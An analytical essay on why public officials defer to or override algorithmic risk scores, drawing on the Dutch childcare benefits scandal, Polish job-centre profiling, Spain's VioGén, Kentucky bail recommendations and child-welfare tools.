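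Satisficing is also Simon's idea. A French parliamentary report that Peeters quotes observed that it is far easier for a judge to follow an algorithm's recommendation than to study a prisoner's record, and that officials who depart from the advice have to defend themselves. Virginia Eubanks found that child-welfare caseworkers in one American county were sometimes tempted to change their own risk assessment to match the algorithm's. Peeters attributes this behaviour to organisational incentives, including specialisation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that Simon saw specialisation as one way organisations help people overcome their limits. It can also give each official a reason to assume that somebody else has checked the data.

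Officials show automation bias when they trust software too much because they believe it is scientific and neutral. Psychologists first documented the bias in fields such as aviation, and the review's evidence from the public sector is modest. One social-work study found that caseworkers used less discretion when their decision tool rested on a theory than when they had to interpret the results themselves. In an experiment on face recognition, people became less accurate with an algorithm's help because they tended to accept its answer.

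By contrast, frontline professionals who deal with people in person sometimes trust their own expertise more than the prediction, or hesitate to act on a score they can't explain to a family.

### Bainbridge and the control problems

Peeters connects these reasons to older research on people who supervise machines. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Automation also makes that contribution harder. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) later used the term "control problem" for the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent, over-reliant or too timid to intervene. They distinguished four versions:

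- Capacity: the system processes more information than a person can check, so she can judge only whether its result looks acceptable. A clerk may notice that a fraud score of 9 is absurd for a particular pensioner, but not that a 7 should have been a 5.
- Attention: people can't keep watching for rare faults. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, even for a highly motivated person, when very little is happening.
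- Currency: people lose skills that they no longer practise, and become less able to do the work without the system.
- Attitude: after a long run of good results, people begin to assume that the system can't be wrong.

Peeters places capacity, attention and currency under bounded rationality, and attitude under automation bias. Satisficing has no clear equivalent on the list because the research on machines deals mainly with psychology, while satisficing is a response to incentives. Satisficing is probably his most useful addition to that research.

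Bainbridge's half hour applies to someone watching a display on which almost nothing changes. A clerk has to act on one file after another, so her attention may fail later or in a different way.

The practical advice in *The agency of algorithms* also addresses only some of the problems the paper identifies. Peeters points out that pilots and financial traders have come to supervise automated systems, a change that has hardly happened in public services. He recommends training officials for this role. Training does little about satisficing, and it would not help an official who can't find out where a record came from.

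### One application for housing support

For example, a woman might apply for housing support after her adult son has moved out, while the municipality still lists him at her address. The benefits software adds his wages to the household's income, and a separate fraud model compares the claim with the registry and gives it a score of 8 out of 10. The clerk sees a recommendation to investigate, and payment is suspended until the clerk decides.

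The design restricts the clerk before she reads anything. Suspending payment is the default, so if she does nothing, the woman gets no money. The clerk sees the 8 but not that the son's address accounts for most of it. Even if she worked out the cause, she couldn't correct the address, because the record belongs to the municipality, and nobody there knows that it has stopped a payment.

She can still override the recommendation. But she may read the 8 as proof that the woman is lying, or assume that the registry and the model together must be more reliable than an applicant. She may suspect an error but decide she doesn't have time to look for it. If tracing an address takes 20 minutes and one flagged file in 50 contains a mistake of this kind, she would spend nearly 17 hours on checks for every mistake she finds. Or she may telephone the woman, hear about the son and believe her.

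Any of the first three thoughts leads to the same referral, but the remedies are different.

| What stops the clerk from clearing the file | What might help |
| --- | --- |
| She takes a score of 8 as proof of fraud | Training in what the score means |
| She trusts the software more than the applicant | Showing staff cases in which it was wrong |
| Checking takes too long and her manager counts closed files | More time, or a target that also counts wrongful referrals |
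| She believes the applicant but can't correct the record | A way to report the error, and authority to pay in the meantime |

The last obstacle favours the design view most clearly, because it doesn't depend on anything in the clerk's mind.

### Records that officials take at face value

The Dutch civil registry is a real network of this kind. Municipalities register births, addresses and other personal details, and agencies throughout the government use this information. *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* quotes Peeters and Widlak, who explain that such registries became so important because a welfare state has to know a great deal about its citizens to decide who is eligible for grants, health care or a pension.

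Peeters and Widlak (2018), in *The digital cage*, studied the automated sharing of these records. The agencies that received the data were responsible for deciding who was eligible, but according to the summary in *The agency of algorithms*, they tended to rely entirely on the records. Nobody had an incentive to look at the person behind the record. The organisations that kept the records came under pressure to act as enforcers, because the agencies using them had a financial interest in data that were up to date and free of fraud. There were also signs that convenience took precedence over due process. In a 2020 follow-up study, the two researchers found that errors spread from one organisation to another because each accepted the data without checking the citizen's situation.

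In *The Digital Cage*, a talk about a book he wrote with Peeters, Widlak describes a model citizen called Esther. She is abroad too often for work and loses nearly everything that depends on her registration, from her parking permit to her right to vote. Her story illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it happens. The mechanism is plausible because every office could apply its own rule correctly to the record it received, so none of the officials involved would see a mistake that called for an override.

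Peeters classifies the agencies' reliance on the registry as satisficing, but the law accounts for some of it. Dutch public bodies must use the population register for the personal data they need, as the national data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Under the "register once" principle, described by the research institute IISD, authorities may not ask citizens again for information already registered. A clerk who takes an address from the screen may therefore be obeying the law rather than saving effort. This supports the claim that design shapes the decision first, but it also means that Peeters's categories can point to the wrong cause.

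Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The Dutch digital infrastructure part 2* goes further and claims that authorities disregard relevant information outside their databases, so they can't properly review their own decisions. It cites the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation and is the country's highest administrative court. In September 2018, the Council warned that citizens could become trapped in a digital system indefinitely.

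Later research suggests that the record may depend on an official's discretion. Robben, Peeters and Widlak (2024) used 61 interviews with social workers and civil servants to study how homeless people in Belgium and the Netherlands register with a municipality. The formal rules were clear, but municipalities created obstacles that discouraged homeless people from registering. A benefits clerk who later finds no address on her screen may treat this as a fact about the applicant, when it results from a decision at the town hall.

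### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a harder test because software, staff, managers and the law all contributed to it. Childcare benefit goes to about 583,000 households. The benefits department of the tax administration paid it in advance, checked claims afterwards and reclaimed money it thought parents should not have received. From 2011, political choices pushed the department towards fighting fraud, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The department then wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024).

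The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2020), a junior finance minister, described the software in a letter to parliament. Since 2013 the department had used a self-learning model with dozens of indicators to estimate whether an application might have a problem. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Combined with other indicators, a foreign nationality made the model more likely to select an application, which staff then checked by hand. The department stopped using the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018 and removed it in April 2019.

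Manual checks can't correct an unequal selection, even if the staff are fair. Suppose 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign parents claim the benefit, and a tenth of each group have made a mistake. The model selects 2 percent of the Dutch claims and 6 percent of the foreign ones. If a tenth of the selected claims in each group contain mistakes, staff who judge every file correctly will find 20 Dutch parents with mistakes and 60 foreign parents. A manager looking only at these totals may conclude that foreign parents are three times as careless, although 10 percent of the checked files in both groups contained mistakes. The real department added the nationality indicator because of findings from earlier inspections. The state secretary's letter gives no details of how the department had counted those findings.

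The data protection authority found that the department had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. Two were also discriminatory: the indicator in the model and the use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud. According to the state secretary's letter, staff in two cases responded to a tip about fraud by requesting data on all applicants with a particular nationality. No score obliged them to do this. The authority decided on a fine on 25 November 2021 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The fine was 2.75 million euros, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

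Accounts of the scandal often merge these findings. Dutch News lists dual nationality as a risk factor, but the model treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Caseworkers could see a second nationality on their screens. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government maintained that caseworkers had not used it to select people, and that the authority had not established otherwise. In investigations of organised fraud, however, staff routinely requested the applicants' nationalities, including any second nationality.

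Much of the damage came from what the department did after a check. It could reclaim an entire benefit over a missing signature or an unreported change of income, so a clerk who correctly found a small mistake could still ruin a family. The Council of State initially upheld this practice, but in October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the department had been able to consider whether a demand was proportionate. Officials who believed the law left them no choice may have had more discretion than they or their managers thought.

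The scandal supports the view that an agency can keep people in the process without protecting the families it deals with, but it is much weaker evidence that staff trusted the software too much. An official who handled parents' objections later said that he had warned his supervisor several times about unfair treatment, with no result. The Dutch State Secretary for Finance also acknowledged that the authority had not examined the consequences for individual parents, so its findings can't be used to work out how many of the wrongly accused families the model had selected. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry also criticised members of parliament and the press for the hype about fraud.

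### Gaps in the scheme and later work

Peeters acknowledged that few empirical studies existed in 2020 and that it was largely untested whether designing in an override leads to fair decisions. Many of his examples come from policing and criminal justice, and the research on human attention comes from settings such as industrial control and driving. Some of the support is other people's opinion, such as the French report's remark about judges, which is plausible but doesn't measure how often judges follow a recommendation.

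Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Peeters among the researchers worried about automation bias in government. Their three experiments, two with Dutch citizens and one with civil servants, found no evidence that people were more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert when other information contradicted the advice. This counts against automation bias, one of Peeters's four factors. The finding has little bearing on satisficing, because the participants had no queue of real applicants, and no bearing on offices that receive unreliable records from elsewhere.

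A bigger weakness is that the scheme lists factors without ranking them or predicting when each will dominate. If officials follow the software, Peeters can point to bounded rationality, satisficing or automation bias, and if they reject it, he can point to frontline work. Almost any result fits. Researchers could make the scheme testable by deriving a different prediction from each factor:

- If satisficing matters most, officials should follow advice more often when the queue is long, and less often once they can override it without filling in a form.
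- If automation bias matters most, telling officials that a system has a poor record should make them more willing to override it, even when their workload stays the same.
- If misreading matters most, replacing a score of 8 with a plain statement of how many similar claims turned out to be fraudulent should change their decisions.

*The agency of algorithms* calls instead for research on predictive algorithms, network decisions, and automation in professional frontline work. Peeters and Schuilenburg later took a wider view in *The Algorithmic Society*, which also covers systems that predict, nudge and constrain people's behaviour, so the clerk's override is only a small part of its subject.

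*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), based on a case study of child welfare, divides discretion into professional expertise, value judgements and the use of heuristics, or mental shortcuts. Value judgements are hard to place in Peeters's scheme, which treats discretion largely as a way to catch errors and undesirable results. A caseworker may find nothing wrong with the score and still have to weigh a child's safety against the harm of separating a family, which may be the hardest part of the decision.

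*Soul of a new machine* urges scholars to open the "black box" and follow how a self-learning algorithm turns raw data into policy recommendations. Peeters had cited an argument that this is not enough, because what matters is how people respond to the output. The childcare case suggests that researchers need to study both the algorithm and people's responses to it. Watching staff check files would not have revealed why those files had been selected. When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked in 2017, the tax administration replied that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The director of the benefits department corrected that answer in April 2019, the same month that investigators visited the department, demanded documents and examined its systems.

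## The view that officials defer to the system

The Dutch childcare scandal gave little evidence that staff trusted their software too much. The idea that officials trust software too much comes largely from aviation research. In the 1990s, psychologists including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people worked with computers that monitored an aircraft's instruments for them.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had participants monitor gauges in a simulated flight task and respond to certain readings. Some participants had only the gauges. Others also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always correct, so anyone who checked them could catch the aid's mistakes. The participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

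Those with the aid made two kinds of error. In an error of omission, they missed an event because the aid had not announced it. In an error of commission, they followed the aid's recommendation although the gauges and their training contradicted it. A benefit clerk makes an error of omission if a fraud score of 2 leads her to overlook a forged payslip, and an error of commission if she refers an obviously honest applicant because the score is 8. The agency is more likely to hear about the mistaken referral, since the applicant may complain.

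In a 2000 follow-up study, the same researchers made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants showed less automation bias. The researchers traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance. They attributed errors of commission partly to not taking other information into account and partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was superior. People therefore seem to defer both because the aid saves them the effort of looking and because they think it is more likely to be right than they are.

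These participants had no queue and no supervisor, and unlike most officials, they could always find the right answer on a gauge.

### Three profiles for Poland's unemployed

The best-documented case of apparent deference in public administration comes from Polish job centres. In 2014 the government introduced a scoring system in almost 350 local offices to decide what help each unemployed person could get. Help was scarce. In 2011, fewer than 13% of the registered unemployed had received a place on a labour market programme, such as training or subsidised work.

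The software used answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment, came from existing records. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from lists of answers that the unemployed person was not supposed to see. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant the person seemed harder to employ. The software calculated totals for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, multiplied them by coefficients, and compared the results with fixed boundaries to propose one of three profiles. The shares below come from Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*.

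| Profile | Share of the unemployed | What it opened | What it closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I, highest "employment potential" | 2% | Job placement, and some attractive help such as money to start a business | Most services meant for profile II, except in justified cases |
| II, average potential | 65% | The widest range of services, if the office had the money | Little formally, but refusing to cooperate could bring sanctions |
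| III, lowest potential | 33% | Optional programmes and outsourced services, which few offices offered | All the regular programmes |

Unemployed people could not appeal against their profile, and some didn't know they had one. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) quotes a man who said the interview had caught him off guard and who learned from the researcher that there were three profiles.

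The ministry calibrated the profiling formula to place about 20 percent of people in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III. It did not try to estimate anyone's chances of finding work, so a counsellor had little basis for believing that the software could assess a person better than she could.

### Why counsellors left the profile alone

Counsellors could change the proposed profile, but they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. Later corrections remained below 4 percent. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to override the software but rarely did. If all counsellors had handled the same number of cases, those who had ever changed a profile would have done so in about 1.2 percent of their cases.

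A counsellor who overrode the result had to type a justification, which the ministry could check later, while accepting it required no explanation. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it registered every change of profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article also written by Niklas, gives lack of time as the main reason for the low override rate and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

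Counsellors had very little time. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which meant seven to eight hours of interviews without a break. The national average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. If writing a justification took five minutes, a counsellor who changed a tenth of the profiles in a day of 65 interviews would have needed another half hour.

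Some counsellors also had a reason to like the result, because they could see people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska it was a big plus that "I don't have to take care of them", and said this left more time for people she could help. Moving someone from profile III to profile II would have given her more work, and the office might have had no place to offer them.

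The official handbook also encouraged a narrow use of the override. It told counsellors they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. The ministry worried that people would lie to get services, so it presented the override partly as a safeguard against lying, although it could also have protected unemployed people from the software's mistakes.

### What shaped oversight in Poland

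Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to ask why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to correct it. They concluded that the reluctance depended on context, and that counsellors also worked around the system without openly overriding it. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking and had not studied such circumstances systematically. She sorts the influences on frontline oversight into four types, and the Polish evidence suggests what each can mean in practice:

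- **Policy.** The ministry described the profile as advice but also wanted offices to make more uniform decisions. A counsellor who overrode the software was using a power the ministry had given her and working against one of its aims.
- **Organisation.** Managers in each office interpreted the policy for their staff, and staffing determined how long an interview could last.
- **Professionalism.** Counsellors differed in how far they saw the profile as their own decision. Niklas reports that many treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others made the profile one part of a broader diagnosis.
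- **Technology.** The software demanded a reason for a change but not for an acceptance, and it offered only fixed answers to open questions.

The fixed answers gave counsellors a less visible way to disagree. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work. Its 22 answers didn't include homelessness or a criminal record, although people often mentioned both. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the missing address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought the problem was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Niklas adds that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

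The records count these cases as acceptances, so they exaggerate how far counsellors deferred. But the workaround also shows that counsellors found an open override unattractive. It also leaves the unemployed person worse off, because nobody can review a judgement that the counsellor has disguised as an answer.

The country's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data it used. The government scrapped the system in 2019. Counsellors' overrides played almost no part in exposing its faults.

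### Police risk ratings in Spain

Police officers in Spain also leave most software ratings unchanged, in cases where a mistake can be fatal. Since 2007, Spain's Interior Ministry has used a system called VioGén to follow cases of violence against women by current or former partners. An officer answers a questionnaire, and the software rates the risk of further violence on a five-step scale up to "extreme". The rating determines how much police protection the woman receives. In an external audit published in 2022, the Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, reported that officers kept the automatic rating in 95 percent of cases.

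The 95 percent is hard to interpret because officers can raise a rating but not lower it. The unchanged ratings include those that officers thought were right and those they thought were too high but could not lower. An unchanged rating can show deference only if the officer thought it was too low, or would have thought so if she had examined the case properly. Officers also answer the questionnaire themselves, so they may have influenced the rating before they saw it, as the Polish counsellors sometimes did.

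The rule has a sensible purpose, since an underestimated risk can be fatal, but it prevents an agency from measuring deference in both directions from the same log.

### Could the officials simply have agreed?

Low override rates may also reflect agreement with the system. In Poland, nobody recorded which profile counsellors would have chosen by themselves, so researchers can't measure how often counsellors deferred.

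If counsellors working alone would have chosen the same profile as the software in 90 percent of cases, they disagreed with it in 10 percent but corrected only 0.58 percent, so they deferred in about 94 percent of disagreements. If they would have agreed in 99 percent of cases, they deferred in 42 percent of disagreements. They could have shown no deference only if they would have agreed in more than 99.4 percent of cases, which seems unlikely for a three-way choice made after a five-minute interview.

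AlgorithmWatch reports an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. This makes it less plausible that counsellors agreed with the system enthusiastically, but they could still have agreed with it in individual cases. A counsellor could find the software useless because its results matched what she already knew.

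A change to the formula offers a better test. In 2015 the ministry recalibrated it to put about 70 percent of people in profile II and 15 percent in each of the others, and expected this to affect the profiles of more than 10 percent of the unemployed. A counsellor with a firm opinion about one of these people would have disagreed with at least one of the two profiles, old or new. If counsellors had such opinions and corrected the profiles they disagreed with, the correction rates before and after the change should have added up to more than 10 percent. Both rates were below 4 percent, so their sum was below 8 percent.

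Counsellors may have resolved some of these disagreements by choosing different answers, and they may have thought either profile was acceptable in a borderline case. But a counsellor who accepts whichever profile appears in such a case leaves the choice to the ministry's formula. Though mild, this deference affected what help people could apply for.

### A recommendation that contained no new prediction

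Better evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges' earlier decisions show how they used risk predictions before anyone recommended how to act on them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout this period, the state used the same checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court officer described the case to the judge by phone and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

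In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. Albright calls this lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the calculation of risk unchanged. A judge who wanted to override the recommendation only had to give a reason, such as "flight risk", over the telephone.

The legislature had chosen a very lenient threshold. About 90 percent of defendants had low or moderate scores, but before the law only 32 percent received lenient bail. A recommendation that matched the judges' existing rate would have covered only scores below 4.

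After the law took effect, lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the change for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31 percent. But the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges might have become more lenient because they were hearing the level for the first time.

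Albright separated the two effects with a cut-off design, comparing defendants with 13 points, who got the recommendation, with those with 14, who did not. After the law, crossing from high to moderate risk raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because the two groups had different criminal records. The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is an estimate of the recommendation's effect. It is an increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent rate of lenient bail among defendants with 14 points.

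She then estimated how often judges had used the risk levels before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, a ratio that suggests judges had considered the levels in about 80 percent of the earlier cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent lowers the recommendation's effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is still an increase of 30 to 40 percent in lenient decisions for these marginal cases.

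This correction assumes that judges had used the levels equally often at both boundaries, and that those who hadn't used them would have responded the same way as those who had. Albright therefore also looked at defendants facing minor charges who had no risk factors. A judge could have learned almost nothing new about them from the label "low risk". The rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

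The 15-point increase raised the rate from 31 percent to about 46 percent, so judges in Kentucky still rejected more than half of the recommendations for lenient bail. Even so, there is good evidence that the advice changed what many of them did. By contrast, nobody knows how much the software changed counsellors' decisions in Poland, where they accepted over 99 percent of the profiles.

### Blame as a reason to follow advice

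Albright explains the result with a simple model of a judge who wants to avoid blame. If the judge releases a defendant without money bail and he commits another crime, the decision looks like a mistake. If the judge sets money bail and the defendant can't pay, there is a cost to jailing him, but nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well. The judge requires money when

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

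The left side applies to release without money bail and the right side to money bail. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct, and she would count the blame for it as a loss of 10 units. Money bail would have a 50 percent chance of keeping him in jail, which she would count as a loss of 3 units. The expected loss is 2 for release and 1.5 for money bail, so she requires money bail. If an official recommendation to release him reduces the potential blame from 10 to 6, the expected loss from release falls to 1.2, and she releases him without money bail. She has not changed her estimate of the risk, and she doesn't need to trust the checklist.

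Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Officials can also be blamed for departing from a risk assessment. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. An official who follows harsh advice rarely faces that kind of criticism.

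The Kentucky study supports this explanation but does not prove it, because it did not measure blame. It is good evidence against the idea that a recommendation works only by telling officials about risk. But the recommendation came from the legislature, and some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes even if nobody would criticise them for doing otherwise. Others may have changed their view of how much risk justifies money bail. Even having to give a short reason for an override might have had some effect.

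Advice can have such effects even without complex software. Albright describes a study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl used calculation errors to measure the influence of American sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low because of these errors still affected sentences. Hausman found that releases by the US immigration enforcement agency fell by half after its software stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the removal of the recommendation may not explain the whole fall.

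### Judges before an election

If judges follow recommendations in order to protect themselves, they should follow them more when they have more to fear. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested whether public scrutiny leads to better use of bail algorithms by studying judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct changed little.

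Trust in the algorithm does not easily explain the timing, because a judge has no reason to think that the algorithm predicts crime better in the weeks before an election. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and the defendant commits a crime, an opponent can easily use the decision against the judge, and that danger is greatest before the election.

The judges might have become more severe without paying more attention to the algorithm, since a judge who detains more people before an election will also follow more recommendations to detain. Albright mentions earlier work by the same three economists, in which judges made harsher decisions after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The fairest comparison would be between defendants who look equally dangerous to the judge but receive different recommendations. If detention rose only for those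 whom the algorithm recommended detaining, a general increase in severity could not explain it.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that scrutiny of this kind will not lead judges to use bail algorithms more effectively. Judges followed the advice more closely for a while, but misconduct changed little. Whether judges' overrides are good or bad on average is a separate question.

### Trust and self-protection

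An official who fears blame may follow advice she already thinks is wrong, because her manager will ask about her decision only if she overrides the software. Showing her more of the software's mistakes would have little effect on what she does.

In the laboratory flight experiments, accountability reduced automation bias, while Polish counsellors who knew that the ministry could check their changes hardly ever made any. These findings are compatible because the two groups were answerable for different things. Participants in the experiments had to answer for their performance or accuracy, so checking the gauges helped them. The counsellors had to justify departures from the software but had no similar duty to justify accepting a wrong profile, so they could avoid criticism by leaving profiles unchanged.

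To find out whether staff defer mainly to protect themselves or because they trust the software too much, an agency could randomly assign its offices to two groups. In the first, supervisors would review a sample of acceptances as closely as overrides. In the second, the agency would regularly tell staff about cases the software got wrong. If overrides rose mainly in the first group, self-protection was probably the bigger problem, while a rise mainly in the second would suggest misplaced trust. The agency would still have to check whether the additional overrides were correct, because staff who expect reviewers to look for independent judgement may start overriding good advice to demonstrate it.

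Comparing how officials respond to lenient and severe advice can also help distinguish trust from fear of blame. Trust in a system should make them more willing to follow either kind, whereas fear of blame should make them especially reluctant to reject a warning, because ignoring one is easy to criticise if something goes wrong. A recommendation to be lenient gives them some protection from blame but may not remove the fear. The Kentucky judges fit that pattern. Many became more lenient when the law recommended it, but most defendants with such a recommendation still faced money bail. The judges may also have thought the legislature's threshold was too generous, in which case they were using their own judgement.

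## The view that officials keep their own judgement

Albright's study of Kentucky's judges ended two years after the 2011 bail law took effect. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) followed the state for longer. Judges released more defendants after the law required them to consider a risk score, but the effect faded within a few years. A researcher might therefore have concluded that judges defer to risk scores or that they make up their own minds, depending on when the study took place.

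Judges may not have had good reasons for returning to their old habits, because an official's own judgement can be prejudiced. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research from Kentucky in which judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

There is a good case that frontline staff stay largely independent of the software that advises them. Many have met the person concerned, have handled hundreds of similar cases and can disregard a score without breaking any rule. Peeters's account of frontline work allows for this. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) object that most studies of criminal justice algorithms assume, usually without data, that officials follow them uncritically. Experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, but that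 comparison can't show how far the advice moved people from what they would have decided alone.

### Social workers who combine the tool with their own judgement

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about three software tools. One tool applied fixed rules and the other two used machine learning. Each interview took about an hour and included three invented cases, which the practitioner had to talk through. Snow sorted the answers into three types of use:

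- **Aversion:** the practitioner said that the tool had no effect on her decisions. Five people fitted this description.
- **Deference:** the practitioner relied entirely on the tool. Only one person did so, and only in some circumstances.
- **Artificing:** the practitioner combined the tool with her own judgement and was willing to reconsider a decision because of it. Nine people did this. Snow coined the word from Simon's "satisficing".

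The numbers add up to 15 because two people showed two types of use. Snow's "aversion" is broader than researchers' usual definition of algorithm aversion, because she didn't assess whether the tool would have improved these people's decisions.

Artificing took many forms. One practitioner treated the tool like an experienced colleague, and others used it to decide which families to see first or to start a conversation earlier. A worker who screened reports of possible harm to children said that a score of 20 made her reread a file she had meant to close, though it might not change her mind. Another thought that years in social work had made people too tolerant of neglect, and that the tool helped her notice this.

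Snow distinguishes expert artificing, in which a practitioner adds her expertise to the tool's advice, from biased artificing, in which she adds mental shortcuts. Seven of the nine people who were artificing did both. In one invented case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance. Snow told the practitioners that their office had closed an almost identical case the week before, and that the child in it turned out to be suffering abuse. Several said they would treat the boy with more caution, which Snow interpreted as a bias towards whatever comes easily to mind. She concedes that it might have been sensible learning, since a tool that missed one abused child may well miss a similar one. Other practitioners were cautious because they already believed that poor attendance was a sign of trouble at home.

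Five conditions separated the people who combined the tool with their judgement from those who ignored it.

| Condition | People who combined the two | People who ignored the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the tool | They could name many of its data sources and knew roughly how it worked | They knew little about its data, and one had "no clue" how it produced a score |
| View of human judgement | They accepted that people miss things and have biases | They thought human judgement superior and expected near-perfection from the tool |
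| Value of the tool | They thought it helped them to work faster and miss less | They thought it added nothing to their work |
| Chance to change the tool | They could suggest improvements | They felt that complaints led nowhere |
| Fit with expectations | The tool mostly confirmed what they thought | Some scores made no sense to them |

Having a chance to change the rule-based tool might affect whether people use it. For example, two users both knew that its data were often out of date. One had complained repeatedly without result and ignored the tool. The other had joined a pilot project to improve the data. She also worked around the problem by using the tool to pick out children for discussion, then giving partner organisations two weeks to collect current information about them.

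The fifth condition is a poor reason for using a tool, as Snow herself says. A social worker who accepts a score because it matches her own judgement may feel more confident, but the score hasn't changed her decision.

It is hard to tell which of the conditions are causes. Someone who has decided to ignore a tool has little reason to learn where its data come from, so poor understanding could result from aversion. Training doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people with the same training on the same tool understood it very differently. Snow also found no link with years of experience, although 13 people are too few to rule one out.

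The figure of nine out of 13 also cannot serve as an estimate of how common artificing is. Two of the four sites were not yet using their tool in everyday work, so practitioners there could only say what they expected to do. The tools' designers arranged the interviews, which may have brought in people friendlier to the software than their colleagues. Snow's test for artificing was also fairly easy to pass, since a willingness to reconsider was enough.

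Some stronger evidence of disagreement comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Snow cites an evaluation of the county's child-protection tool, in which 39 percent of practitioners did not refer cases for further assessment when the tool required it. Polish job counsellors overrode their software far less often. The 39 percent figure does not show whether the American practitioners were right to override the tool.

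### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

In July 2020 Pennsylvania's criminal courts began to use software that estimates the risk that an offender will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. It assigns points for characteristics such as age, gender, the current offence and earlier convictions, and adds them up to a total between 0 and 18. Someone under 21 gets 5 points for age, and someone over 49 gets none. The judge never sees the total. A small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, which might help the judge identify people suited to an alternative sentence.

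Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the commission that developed the tool. She also visited two courthouses. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the box, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report.

Pruss acknowledges that she takes part in campaigns against such technology, and only 17 percent of the judges she approached agreed to an interview. But the commission's own figures support her finding, because the rate at which judges ordered reports did not change after the tool was introduced. She also thinks judges who knew about risk tools were more likely to talk to her. If so, judges elsewhere in the state may have used the box even less.

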